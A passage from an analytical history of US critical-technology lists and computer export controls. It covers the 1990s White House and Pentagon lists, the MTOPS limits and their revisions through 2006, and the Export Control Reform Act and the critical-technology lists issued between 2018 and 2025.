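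Ding and Dafoe later proposed a stricter test. They multiply three factors: how important the technology is, how much companies or military services will neglect it if left to themselves, and how far the resulting gains or losses fall on one country rather than its rivals. A technology that scores near zero on any factor is therefore not strategic, even if it scores high on the other two. Machine guns matter to an army, for example, but it can readily buy them, so they need no special attention from the head of government. Basic medical research may be underfunded, but its benefits also spread to rivals.

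This test would have shortened the 1991 lists and might also have added some unglamorous entries. In November 1988 Avtex, an American clothing-materials company, announced it was closing. It turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets, and the existing stock would have run out before anyone could certify a replacement. The government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep the company open. The Pentagon's first plan, published four months later, selected technologies for their contribution to the quality of weapons, a rule under which a fibre that is critical only because one company makes it would not stand out.

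Ding and Dafoe developed their test decades later, knowing about the failures, and they admit that finding over-broad entries is an easy test for any theory. The three factors also have no units, and a committee could disagree about all of them. But to apply the second factor, the compilers would at least have had to ask what the government should do that companies would not do anyway.

### The later White House reports

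The Office of Science and Technology Policy published further reports in 1993, 1995 and 1998. According to the White House's *Technology Selection and Analysis* (1995), an appendix to the third report, the compilers began with a list of candidates and kept those that met at least one of several criteria. Committees of federal agencies commented on the draft, partly to fill gaps and make sure it included the most important applications. A review group of senior officials and members of the president's science advisory committee then approved it.

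The first criterion was that a technology directly supported the administration's own goals, as stated in a May 1994 memo on research priorities. An official who consulted the list for advice on priorities could therefore find only what the previous year's memo had already said. Another criterion, much closer to the test that Ding and Dafoe later proposed, was that companies would invest too little without federal support, perhaps because no single company could expect to recover the cost. But a technology had to meet only one criterion, so it could get onto the list without meeting this one.

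The White House's *National Critical Technologies Report* (1995) listed seven categories of technology, divided into 27 areas. One of the two areas under "Materials" was also called "Materials".

RAND had done background research for the 1993 report, and it wrote the fourth report, *New Forces at Work* (Popper, Wagner and Larson, 1998), with little involvement from the White House office. RAND's researchers interviewed senior managers at 39 companies instead of updating the list. They met most of the managers individually, at the managers' own offices, and asked which technologies were critical to their company or industry, and why.

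Software came up far more often than anything else, as both a source of growth and a bottleneck. The next most frequent answers were microelectronics and telecommunications, advanced manufacturing, materials, and sensors and imaging. SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, reported that these five categories had not changed since the first assessment in 1991.

SSTI's claim is wrong as stated. The 1991 panel had six categories, including biotechnology, transportation, and energy and the environment, none of which is among the five. The five are really the answers that managers gave most often, not categories. SSTI may have been thinking of the fact that all five have close counterparts on the 1991 list. The official categories also barely changed between 1991 and 1995. The compilers split energy from the environment, renamed biotechnology "living systems" and shortened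 the heading for transportation.

This evidence does not show that the list was stale. The White House lists mostly avoided going out of date because they were vague. An entry such as "software" can remain accurate for decades, whereas the Pentagon's specific figure for microprocessors became outdated once chips exceeded it.

### Whose interests shaped the lists

The aerospace association and the computer companies each wrote a list for their own industry. The aerospace association's criterion of "needs more emphasis" is good evidence that a wish for funding affected its choices, though the association published the criterion under its own name, so nobody was misled. For the Council on Competitiveness's list, experts nominated technologies for their own industries, but leaders from business, unions and universities checked the nominations before the council combined them.

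The overlap between the industry and government lists is poor evidence for the more serious charge, that industry shaped the government's lists. The computer companies published their list in July 1990, after the Pentagon had issued its first two plans, so the Pentagon can't have copied it in those plans. The aerospace list came first, but aerospace companies build the Pentagon's aircraft, and both would probably have listed jet propulsion even if they had never spoken.

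NNCTA concluded that past lists often did little more than reflect stakeholder interests. It cites four earlier studies but gives no example of a company getting an entry added. One of those studies, the National Academy of Engineering's review, says, more mildly, that many of the groups writing reports existed to advocate for technology, while economists and economic officials who doubted that technology was the key to competitiveness stayed outside those groups. That could bias a whole set of lists towards new technology even if no company lobbied for its own product. The review also found that industry seemed to be asking for fewer special favours than in earlier rounds of the debate.

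RAND's interviews come closest to testing how much a person's position affects which technologies they call critical. The researchers asked executives to answer first for their companies and then, on the same day or nearly so, as technically literate members of the public. *Critical Technologies* (Popper 1998) reports that energy, environmental and living-systems technologies featured much more in the second set of answers. This doesn't show that anyone was dishonest, because the question had changed too. But a government that asks companies which technologies are critical will learn which ones matter to those companies, even if every executive is candid.

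The executives were also fairly restrained in asking for government help. FYI's *New Forces at Work* (1998), a science-policy news service's summary of the study, says that they wanted the government to keep funding basic research and higher education, but agreed less about its role as the proposed support became more specific. A group trying to steer the list for its own benefit would more likely have asked for money for its products.

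The machine-tool case suggests that lobbying is not behind every bad designation. Ding and Dafoe conclude that concern about the defence industry drove the import limits, and that the machine-tool makers were numerous and scattered, which made it hard for them to organise. Officials drew the category too broadly on their own. The clearest documented influence on a government list also came from inside government, when the 1995 compilers let technologies qualify by fitting the president's priorities.

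### Whether any budget changed

No budget or programme clearly originated in one of these lists. The best candidate is the Advanced Technology Program, through which the Commerce Department shared the cost of risky early-stage research with companies. But President Reagan signed the law creating it in 1988, and the White House proposed tripling its budget in 1990, before the panel had reported. Only the earlier lists could have influenced that proposal, and *What's Next for Technology Policy?* credits it to more than a year of manoeuvring by Bromley and his staff.

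The Pentagon's 1990 plan estimated how much the Defense and Energy departments were spending on each technology, and its 1991 plan gave annual totals up to 1997. But these figures don't show that the list changed spending. A Department of Defense task force noted that the critical-technology lists identified areas of concern but that the department still lacked a comprehensive investment strategy.

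The breadth of the White House lists makes their effect even harder to detect. *Federal Government Activities*, a chapter of the White House's 1995 report, says that a significant share of the roughly $70 billion federal research budget directly involved critical technologies. When a list covers that much, almost any increase in research spending will go partly to something on it. The Los Angeles Times column had already observed that funding was rising for most of the 1991 panel's technologies, and suggested that the panel had chosen safe entries.

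Nanotechnology is a more telling case because it became a large programme across several agencies. The 1991 and 1995 lists each had an entry for nanofabrication, but the 1998 report did not focus on nanotechnology. Around that time, the White House office that had commissioned the report began separate discussions that led to the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The National Academies' *Understanding Trends in Science and Technology Critical to US Prosperity* uses this to illustrate its conclusion that the reports had no apparent formal effect on federal technology policy.

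That conclusion draws on *Identifying critical technologies in the United States* (Popper and Wagner, 2003), which examines why the federal effort of 1989 to 1999 largely failed to hold officials' attention. Popper and Wagner had worked on the 1998 report and had good reason to find that the reports mattered, so their doubts carry more weight than an outsider's would.

The reports had some informal use. People involved in them said that federal agencies and state and local governments based policies on them. One traceable example is a May 1992 Energy Department workshop, where about 100 scientists, engineers and managers discussed research opportunities. The department's *Critical technologies research* presents the panel's six areas as background to the meeting. The Defense Security Service similarly used the Pentagon's list as a shared set of headings.

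### The case for the discussion

Defenders of the lists could accept most of this and still think they were worth making. The National Academy of Engineering argued that American policy changes when enough people agree, and that the reports had brought government, industry, universities and unions into the same debate. On this view, the lists were useful mainly for bringing these groups together. Even the 1991 panel said the challenge was to develop and use critical technologies quickly, not to identify them.

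Robert Costello, a former Pentagon official, gave a more limited defence of the lists in the Los Angeles Times column. He said they force people to set at least some priorities but are marginal unless someone ties them to an agenda for action. The 1991 panel's list did little to set priorities, since it was unranked, and was not closely tied to such an agenda.

RAND's interviews give more support to the argument about discussion. Many executives thought the government was useful for bringing companies together to discuss standards before they began competing. Popper argued that a review would produce more useful results if government and industry both took part continuously, but acknowledged that the people in charge of the reports had so far found such an exchange too difficult to keep going. The discussion that was supposed to justify the lists had mostly not continued from one report to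 the next.

Some of the ideas lasted. *What's Next for Technology Policy?* credits the movement with helping to make public-private partnerships respectable, and with a shift at the National Science Foundation towards rewarding prototypes as well as discoveries. It is hard to say how much of this came from the lists, because the same people were also arguing for a more active technology policy in other ways.

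The original worry had also eased by 1998, when Popper reported that American industry had changed its behaviour enough to deal with many of the concerns of the early 1990s. Executives still complained of relying on foreign manufacturing equipment. The panel and the duty to report both ended on 31 December 2000 under an expiry clause in the law that created the panel, so Congress did not have to decide whether to keep it going.

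## Computer-speed limits in US export controls, 1993 to 2006

Unlike the vague White House lists, the Commerce Department's controls on fast computers set an exact speed limit. Exporters needed a licence to sell faster machines to countries such as China or Russia. Presidents raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, to nearly a thousand times its original level.

Computer speed was a proxy for danger, much as training compute is for AI models. Officials worried that foreign governments would use American computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes or direct battles. A licensing officer can determine a computer's speed from its design, but not which of these uses the buyer intends.

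### What the measure counted

From August 1991 to April 2006, Commerce rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), an estimate of how many calculations a machine could do each second if all its processors ran at full speed. Exporters calculated the rating from the machine's design, so they did not have to run a test program. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a rating for export control has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number.

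According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

The rating depended heavily on clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. It ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory, so two machines with the same rating could take different amounts of time to do the same job. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials, academics and industry representatives met in December 1997 and found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. By 2000, government and industry experts considered the measure invalid.

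From 1996 the limit also depended on the buyer's country, which Commerce placed in one of four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. For Tier 2, which included countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia, they needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Commerce essentially banned exports to Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Exporters had to judge whether a Tier 3 customer was civilian or military. This was difficult in China because sometimes only the US government had the necessary information.

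### Seven increases in eight years

The table shows the limits above which an exporter needed a licence. From 1996 onwards, the figures are for Tier 3.

| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force in 1993 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
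| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose by a factor of about 974 over eight years, an average of one doubling about every ten months. At this pace, a rating that was wrong by a factor of two did no more harm than a limit that was ten months out of date.

The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold between July 1999 and January 2002. Faster chips explain only part of this rise. In August 2000, officials set the limit at 28,000, slightly above the rating they expected for a coming eight-processor computer. In January 2002, they set it at 190,000, roughly the rating of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. Itanium's rating had hardly changed from the 6,132 that the industry forecast in early 2000, since McLoughlin and Fergusson give 6,500 for 2002. Most of the nearly sevenfold increase between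 those two limits came from treating a 32-processor server, instead of an eight-processor computer, as an ordinary machine.

The changes also left some rules and inspections out of date. A separate rule on handling certain licence applications used a cut-off of 500 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledges that officials repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main limit. In early 2002 Commerce had about 700 outstanding checks on American computers in China, and a senior official testified that some of these machines were no longer fast enough to need controls.

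The 1996 increase relied heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. The study concluded that computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers rated at 7,000 would become so by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no empirical evidence for these conclusions. The departments had also asked how countries of concern could use such computers militarily, but the study's principal author said the government had not collected enough data to answer. Commerce issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. After the change, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers.

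In November 1997, Congress required the president to justify each further increase in a report. It also required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president could raise this notification level, but the change took effect only after six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days. The six-month wait gave officials a reason to plan for machines that were not yet on sale, and the reports in 2000 relied on industry forecasts for the following six months.

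### The industry's letter and the 2002 increase

American computer makers and trade associations pressed for higher limits through the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports (CCRE). In March 1999, the coalition warned that an ordinary personal computer would exceed 2,000 MTOPS within a year (CCRE 1999). When the government raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the coalition welcomed the decision but called it a short-term fix that would soon be obsolete (*CCRE Welcomes Update of Computer Export Thresholds*).

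In August 2001, the coalition wrote to Commerce to ask for another increase. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), industry representatives then told Defense Department officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. They said China was the important long-term market and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed at 85,000. On 28 December 2001, President Bush notified Congress that the new limit would be 190,000. The accompanying report said that such servers would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies as producers, including IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Japan's NEC.

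GAO contacted all ten. As of May 2002, only Unisys was making a server with 32 Itanium processors. Some of the others planned to make one in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to because they saw no software or market for such a powerful machine. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002. IT World Canada noted that even Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had not released a server with more than 16 of the chips.

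Commerce could have checked the forecast through a foreign availability assessment, which its regulations provide for. Such an assessment establishes whether buyers can get enough of a comparable product from non-American sources to make the control ineffective. Officials told GAO that they had not done one because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said that the department lacked the resources. Commerce had looked at the manufacturers' websites, but GAO found little there that was not already in the coalition's letter.

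This is stronger evidence of capture than anything in the history of the White House lists. The officials who prepared the report confirmed that the industry's letter had prompted it. The forecast was wrong, and one of the coalition's two co-chairs was the director of government affairs at the only company with a suitable server to sell.

But Commerce had other reasons to act. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom as the forum for coordinating export controls, wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. Commerce also did not always accept what companies told it, and had rejected similar claims from makers of chip-manufacturing equipment even when they proved that foreign rivals were already selling to controlled destinations. The immediate commercial stakes were also small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS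 or more, and approved 15. The officials may simply have believed the industry because they had no forecast of their own.

### The three analyses the law required

The 1997 law listed what the president's report had to cover. GAO found the December 2001 report inadequate on every point.

| Required analysis | What the report offered | What GAO found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability of such computers from other countries | A forecast that ten companies would be making 32-processor servers in early 2002 | Only one was, and officials had not verified the forecast independently |
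| All potential military uses at the new speeds | General examples, such as weapons design and codebreaking | Little information about what a buyer could do between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS |
| Effect of those uses on national security | A statement that countries without the necessary experience would gain little | Nothing about China and Russia, which had the experience |

Earlier reports had similar gaps. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, although a study for the government had identified 172 that ran on computers rated at up to 28,000 MTOPS.

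The way officials chose the limit helps explain the omissions. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 figure was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of Commerce's annual report on export controls, says that officials should set the limit just above the speed that risky buyers can already get from non-American sources.

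There is a good argument for this, since a lower limit would cost American companies sales without keeping the computers from anyone. But a calculation that helps to design a nuclear weapon remains just as dangerous when faster computers go on sale. In 2001 the Energy Department concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The limit for China had passed that level in 1999. By 2002, computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

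However, it would have been hard to find a better limit by studying military uses. Defense officials doubted that anyone could compile a complete list of these uses. They also told GAO that weapons designers use whatever computing power they have, and that more power gives them answers sooner. If so, the danger increases gradually with speed, and a study could have shown what military capability each increase in the limit made available without identifying a natural place to set it.

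### Joining slower computers together

Buyers could also get around the limit by clustering, which means connecting many ordinary computers to work on one problem. Each computer could be slow enough to export without a licence. In December 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. According to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore, one of America's nuclear weapons laboratories, clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

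Clusters had drawbacks. Livermore estimated that they performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built machines of a similar kind. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, though this was less of an obstacle in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems can't be divided into parts that run at the same time, and clusters might also be too slow for battlefield tasks that need an immediate answer.

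When GAO criticised the 2002 increase, Commerce replied by quoting GAO's own earlier conclusion that clusters had already made the controls ineffective, so raising the limit would make little difference. GAO answered that clusters were still slower than single machines and difficult to run, and that a limit of 190,000 would let their users buy a fast computer instead.

The State Department agreed that the president's report had gaps, but maintained that effective control of high-performance computers was no longer possible. It argued that countries could do the vast majority of weapons calculations on uncontrolled computers, though perhaps slightly more slowly. It pointed out that US nuclear laboratories were moving from central mainframes to networks and working on larger clusters of ordinary workstations.

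An October 2001 Defense Department study, however, had found that clusters did not match the overall performance of stand-alone American machines, and that foreign use of clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of high-performance computer. Defense officials responsible for science and for technology security policy thought clustering had made the controls ineffective, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought countries of concern still faced significant obstacles.

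Both departments could have been right about the technology, because a cluster may handle most weapons calculations well enough and still be much worse than a supercomputer at the rest. To decide whether the controls were worth keeping, officials needed to know which calculations clusters handled poorly and how much those calculations mattered to a country such as China. The analyses of military uses and national security that Congress had demanded would have been the obvious place to find out.

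### A new measure in 2006

MTOPS lasted for years after the experts had given up on it, partly because Congress had written it into the 1997 law. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard existed, but kept them because the law required them. Later that year, American negotiators cited the law in opposing a European proposal to abolish the MTOPS limit. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions.

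In 2000, GAO collected twelve ideas for improving the controls. Commerce's technical advisers had considered counting processors, but computer experts could not agree on what a processor was. Another proposal was to require a licence for any computer fast enough to join a public list of the world's 500 most powerful machines, so that the limit would rise automatically as computers improved. A related idea was to tie the limit to sales of mass-produced chips. A government official objected that such a limit would not be based on national security, though the same objection applied to the limits that officials were already setting by hand.

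The government eventually chose Adjusted Peak Performance, which a committee of industry and government representatives had developed. This measure counts only high-precision arithmetic, the kind scientific simulations need. MTOPS had also counted simpler operations that ordinary chips used for multimedia, so it could overstate those chips' scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

An exporter calculates the new rating by multiplying each processor's peak rate of high-precision additions and multiplications by a weight, then adding up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Officials based the weights on the share of theoretical speed each type achieved in practice, and described 0.3 as a rough approximation. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), or a trillion weighted operations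 per second. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement unanimously accepted the measure and a limit of 0.75 WT, although the State Department had told GAO three years earlier that a similar measure would be unacceptable to them.

The new measure still did not count the combined performance of servers that buyers clustered themselves. In one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's examples, an ordinary processor performs 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT, so a server with four such processors is rated at 0.00624 WT. If a Cray supercomputer connects 1,024 of these processors through its own specialised network, the exporter counts them all, and the rating of about 1.6 WT is more than twice the limit. If a buyer connects 256 of the servers through a standard office network, the cluster also has 1,024 processors, but the rating stays at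 0.00624 WT. Officials had decided to concentrate on specialised machines that they thought they could still control.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new limit still did not fully meet any of the three requirements. Officials had collected a great deal of data but had not recorded how they derived 0.75 WT from it, so GAO could not tell why they chose it over the other limits they considered. They had also relied on the list of the 500 most powerful computers, whose entries come from the computers' owners and makers. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for countries of concern since the 2002 increase, 28 would no longer need a licence. GAO did not assess whether the new formula was the best replacement for MTOPS.

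Commerce and Defense rejected most of this criticism. They said they had compared the list with Defense's test results and found the two consistent. Defense argued that listing every military use was impractical because there were so many and computers changed so fast. Officials had instead examined 94 high-performance systems that the government was using for military and nuclear research. GAO replied that the president's report had not told Congress that the requirement was impractical, and that the departments had not asked Congress to change it.

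GAO showed that the limit was poorly documented, but not that it was wrong. The departments had at least compared government test data with a list of existing machines, whereas in 2001 they had accepted a sales forecast. The new limit still needed revising as computers improved. The Wassenaar members agreed on a higher one in December 2009, but the president did not send Congress the required justification until February 2011.

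## The revival of critical-technology lists, 2018 to 2026

Export controls work best on products that no other country can make, and the United States now makes fewer of these. Its share of the world's spending on research and development fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2018, according to *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. By 2018 China was close behind the United States in many technologies and perhaps ahead in some. China's policy of military-civil fusion also steered civilian research towards the armed forces, so American officials could no longer assume that a sale to a civilian Chinese company was harmless.

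Congress responded in August 2018 with two laws inside its annual defence bill. One, the Export Control Reform Act, replaced the 1979 Act, which had required the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies. The other tightened the screening of foreign investment. In the same bill, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to keep a new list of technologies to protect. The White House published its own list in 2020, and Congress included another in the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022.

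### What Commerce proposed and what it controlled

The Export Control Reform Act required an "ongoing interagency process", led by the Commerce Department, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and not already controlled. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that Commerce then had to require a licence to export these technologies to any country under an American arms embargo, including China. Before imposing a control of its own, Commerce had to consider whether other countries were developing the technology, whether the control would work, and whether it would hold back American research.

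A new control can also require a foreign investor to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) before buying into a company that makes the item, according to the law firm Linklaters' guide *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update*. CFIUS screens such deals for security risks.

Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational", just as it had not defined "critical" for the 1991 panel. In November 2018, Commerce asked the public for help and listed 45 sample technologies in 14 categories, including artificial intelligence, biotechnology, robotics and logistics. It received 246 responses, and industry groups urged it to keep any controls narrow.

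| Date | What Commerce did |
| --- | --- |
| May 2019 | Controlled five items, including certain microwave transistors and underwater transducers |
| January 2020 | Put a temporary control on software that automates the analysis of geospatial images |
| June 2020 | Controlled 24 chemicals and a type of chamber for growing microorganisms |
| August 2020 | Asked how to define "foundational", without suggesting any technologies |
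| October 2020 | Controlled six items, including software for making advanced chips and craft for sub-orbital flight |
| May 2022 | Proposed controls on four marine toxins |
| August 2022 | Controlled four items, including software for designing a new kind of transistor |
| September 2024 | Created a class of controls matched to those of partner countries |

The 14 broad categories of 2018 led to very specific controls. In artificial intelligence, for instance, Commerce had controlled one kind of image-analysis software by mid-2021. It had also controlled 24 chemicals that did not clearly belong to any of the categories.

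Most of the early controls came from international groups rather than from Commerce. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed to control the items in the May 2019 and October 2020 rules, and members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, had agreed on those in the June 2020 rule. Only the control on imagery software began in the United States, and Commerce did not say it was acting under the new mandate when it imposed that control. Congress had wanted the new process to add to the existing international work, but for the first two years the process mostly relabelled controls that these groups had already agreed on.

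*Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff paper for a congressional commission on China, concluded that Commerce had failed to carry out its responsibilities because it had finished neither list. Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, read the law differently. His *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) said that the Act required only a continuing process for adding items to the Commerce Control List, not a separate list, and credited the Trump administration with more than 35 new controls on emerging technologies.

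Wolf's reading fits the wording of the Act better. A separate list would have added little, because Commerce would still have had to write a control-list entry for each technology on it. But the number of controls is a poor measure of whether Commerce had dealt with the technologies Congress was worried about. The table has 37 items up to October 2020 if each chemical is counted separately, and 24 of them are chemicals.

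### Why identification was slow

Commerce said it was taking time because it wanted other countries to adopt the same controls. In September 2021 its acting undersecretary for export controls, Jeremy Pelter, told the commission that the department would consider ways to speed up but would not abandon its work with allies just to publish controls sooner, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2021).

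If only the United States restricts exports of a product, foreign customers can buy from a rival supplier, which can spend the income on developing a better one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) gives the example of commercial satellites. American companies had about 75 percent of the world market before Washington tightened its rules in 1998, and less than half by 2012. Other countries' satellite industries might have grown anyway, but 35 percent of nearly 1,000 respondents to a Commerce Department survey reported losing sales of space products and services because of export rules.

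International agreement is slow, however, and sometimes impossible. Wassenaar changes its lists only by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any change. Its mandate covers weapons and the goods used to make them, so it was a poor forum for controls meant to preserve a lead in commercial technology.

Wolf thought the more basic problem was that nobody had decided what the controls were for. When governments agreed to control missiles, engineers could take a missile apart and list the components, software and know-how needed to build one. Officials can't break down "artificial intelligence" in the same way, because it is largely know-how that moves between countries every day and runs on widely available equipment. They first had to know whether the aim was to slow China's army, protect American market share or prevent human rights abuses, because each aim would produce a different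 list. Wolf argued that until an administration chose an aim, nobody could say whether Commerce was moving too slowly.

Wolf also acknowledged that choosing openly has a drawback, because companies that learn what the government plans to control may move the work abroad before the rule takes effect. But vague rules cause problems too. CNAS describes how the chip maker Micron waited for licences to export to China while several American competitors decided that their own products did not need them and kept selling. This difference is strong evidence that the rules were vague.

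The delay mattered most for investment screening. From late 2018, the Treasury required investors to notify CFIUS of certain deals in 27 industries, and this pilot programme captured 114 transactions before it ended in February 2020. A later rule tied the duty to Commerce's export controls instead, so it did not cover technologies that Commerce had not yet identified. Rafaelof cites an estimate that American AI start-ups attracted just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and argues that clear definitions would probably have required some of those investors to notify CFIUS.

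While the list was unfinished, CFIUS could still block a deal without a notification, but it had to find the deal itself. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors.

In May 2022, after almost four years, Commerce stopped trying to distinguish "emerging" from "foundational" technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) was proposing to control four toxins that marine organisms produce. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) explained that a toxin that has always existed can hardly be "emerging", but new methods of synthesising and collecting it might be. The Bureau said that Congress had attached no legal difference to the two words, and that it would call everything it identified under the mandate a "Section 1758 technology", after the relevant section of the Act.

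The pace then improved somewhat. In August 2022, Commerce published controls on four items that Wassenaar had agreed on only the previous December: gallium oxide and diamond for use in semiconductors, the transistor-design software, and a combustion technology for gas turbines. According to *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Commerce published these controls ahead of the rest of that year's batch because the items met the criteria of Section 1758.

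In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security bypassed the international bodies and issued controls that several partner countries had also adopted. Wolf had recommended in 2021 that the United States work with small groups of allies that make the relevant technology. The bureau now has an Emerging Technology Division for this work. According to the bureau's *Emerging Technology Division* page, the division's staff assess foreign availability, a check that Commerce skipped before raising the computer limit in 2002.

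### The White House lists of 2020 to 2024

The White House's list of critical technologies imposed no duties on anyone, so it avoided the difficulties Commerce had faced with export controls. President Trump released the first version in October 2020 as part of a national strategy, and the Biden administration expanded it in February 2022. The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022) names 19 areas, including AI, biotechnologies, hypersonics and quantum information. Commerce had suggested many of these categories in 2018 but could not turn them directly into controls.

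Officials from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices spent a year compiling the 2022 list by consensus, each contributing subfields that their own organisation thought might be critical. This method makes it easier to add an entry than to refuse one. Sensing had 15 subfields, including separate ones for transport, security, health and energy, and the departments responsible for all four had seats on the committee. A committee trying to keep the list short would probably have used a single entry for sensing, though this doesn't prove that anyone was protecting a budget.

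The list also had an editing problem. "Networked Sensors and Sensing" was one of the 19 areas, although another was called "Advanced and Networked Sensing and Signature Management". The first had none of the subfields that were supposed to describe each area's scope.

The document was meant as a resource that agencies "may consult" when they planned research, recruited foreign talent or protected sensitive work. It included a warning against reading it as "a priority list for either policy development or funding".

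The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) kept the warning, cut the number of areas to 18 and said the list would be revised at least every two years. Ambrose's *White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024) found most of the technologies unchanged. It reported that the update had merged renewable and nuclear energy into one area, made navigation and timing a separate area, and added generative AI as a subfield.

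Ambrose also identified two concrete uses of the list. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included measures to ease visas for experts in critical and emerging technologies and used the list to define those technologies. The White House had also picked some of the listed technologies as a focus for American work on international technical standards.

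An item does not need an export licence merely because its technology is on the White House list of critical technologies. CFIUS, which screens foreign investment, defines critical technologies by the export-control lists instead. AIP's *The Week of August 24, 2026* (2026), a science-policy bulletin, describes the White House list as one used in export controls and in setting research priorities. The list could have influenced officials who write those controls or award grants, but no particular control or grant can be traced to it.

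Universities have still had to pay attention to the White House list. Stony Brook University's *Critical & Emerging Technologies* page, which advises researchers on security rules, warns that federal agencies, laws and funding programmes may each define critical technologies differently. Researchers therefore have to check their own sponsor's requirements rather than rely on the White House list alone.

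### The Pentagon's lists for protection and research

The Pentagon began compiling another protection list in 2016, five years after it stopped updating the list of militarily critical technologies. In October 2018 it set up a task force to reform how it protected technology, and the task force managed the list from 2019. The list was meant to be more specific than its predecessors and to identify which weapons programmes, or parts of them, needed protection and what measures each should receive.

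GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies*, an audit published in January 2021, found that the Pentagon had not decided how to communicate its list of critical technologies inside the department or to other agencies. Officials at the State, Commerce and Treasury departments told the auditors that the list could help them protect what mattered most to the Pentagon if it were communicated effectively. The Pentagon had also not decided how to measure whether the protections worked or which office would take over from the task force.

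The Pentagon acted almost immediately on GAO's recommendation about communicating the list. In January 2021 it sent a memo telling recipients to pass the 2020 list on to the relevant offices and agencies, and it planned to do the same each year. GAO treated the recommendation as carried out. This shows that the Pentagon had a way to distribute the list, but not that a licensing officer at Commerce ever consulted it, and the history of the old list is a reason to ask whether one did. GAO's *Protecting Critical Technologies* records that the task force dissolved in June 2021 and the Pentagon's research office took over.

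The third gap lasted much longer. In November 2024, almost four years after the audit, the Pentagon still had no measures for tracking whether its offices had put the protections in place or whether those protections were sufficient, so it could not say what difference its annual list made.

The research office also keeps a priority list, called the critical technology areas, to guide spending on new weapons. By 2025 it had 14 entries. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, decided this was too many, and on 17 November 2025 the War Department, as the Pentagon had begun to call itself, announced a list of six. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, they are applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying troops under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy, and scaled hypersonics. *War Department narrows technology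 development focus to half dozen areas* (Lopez, 2025), the official account, quotes Michael calling the six "not just priorities" but "imperatives".

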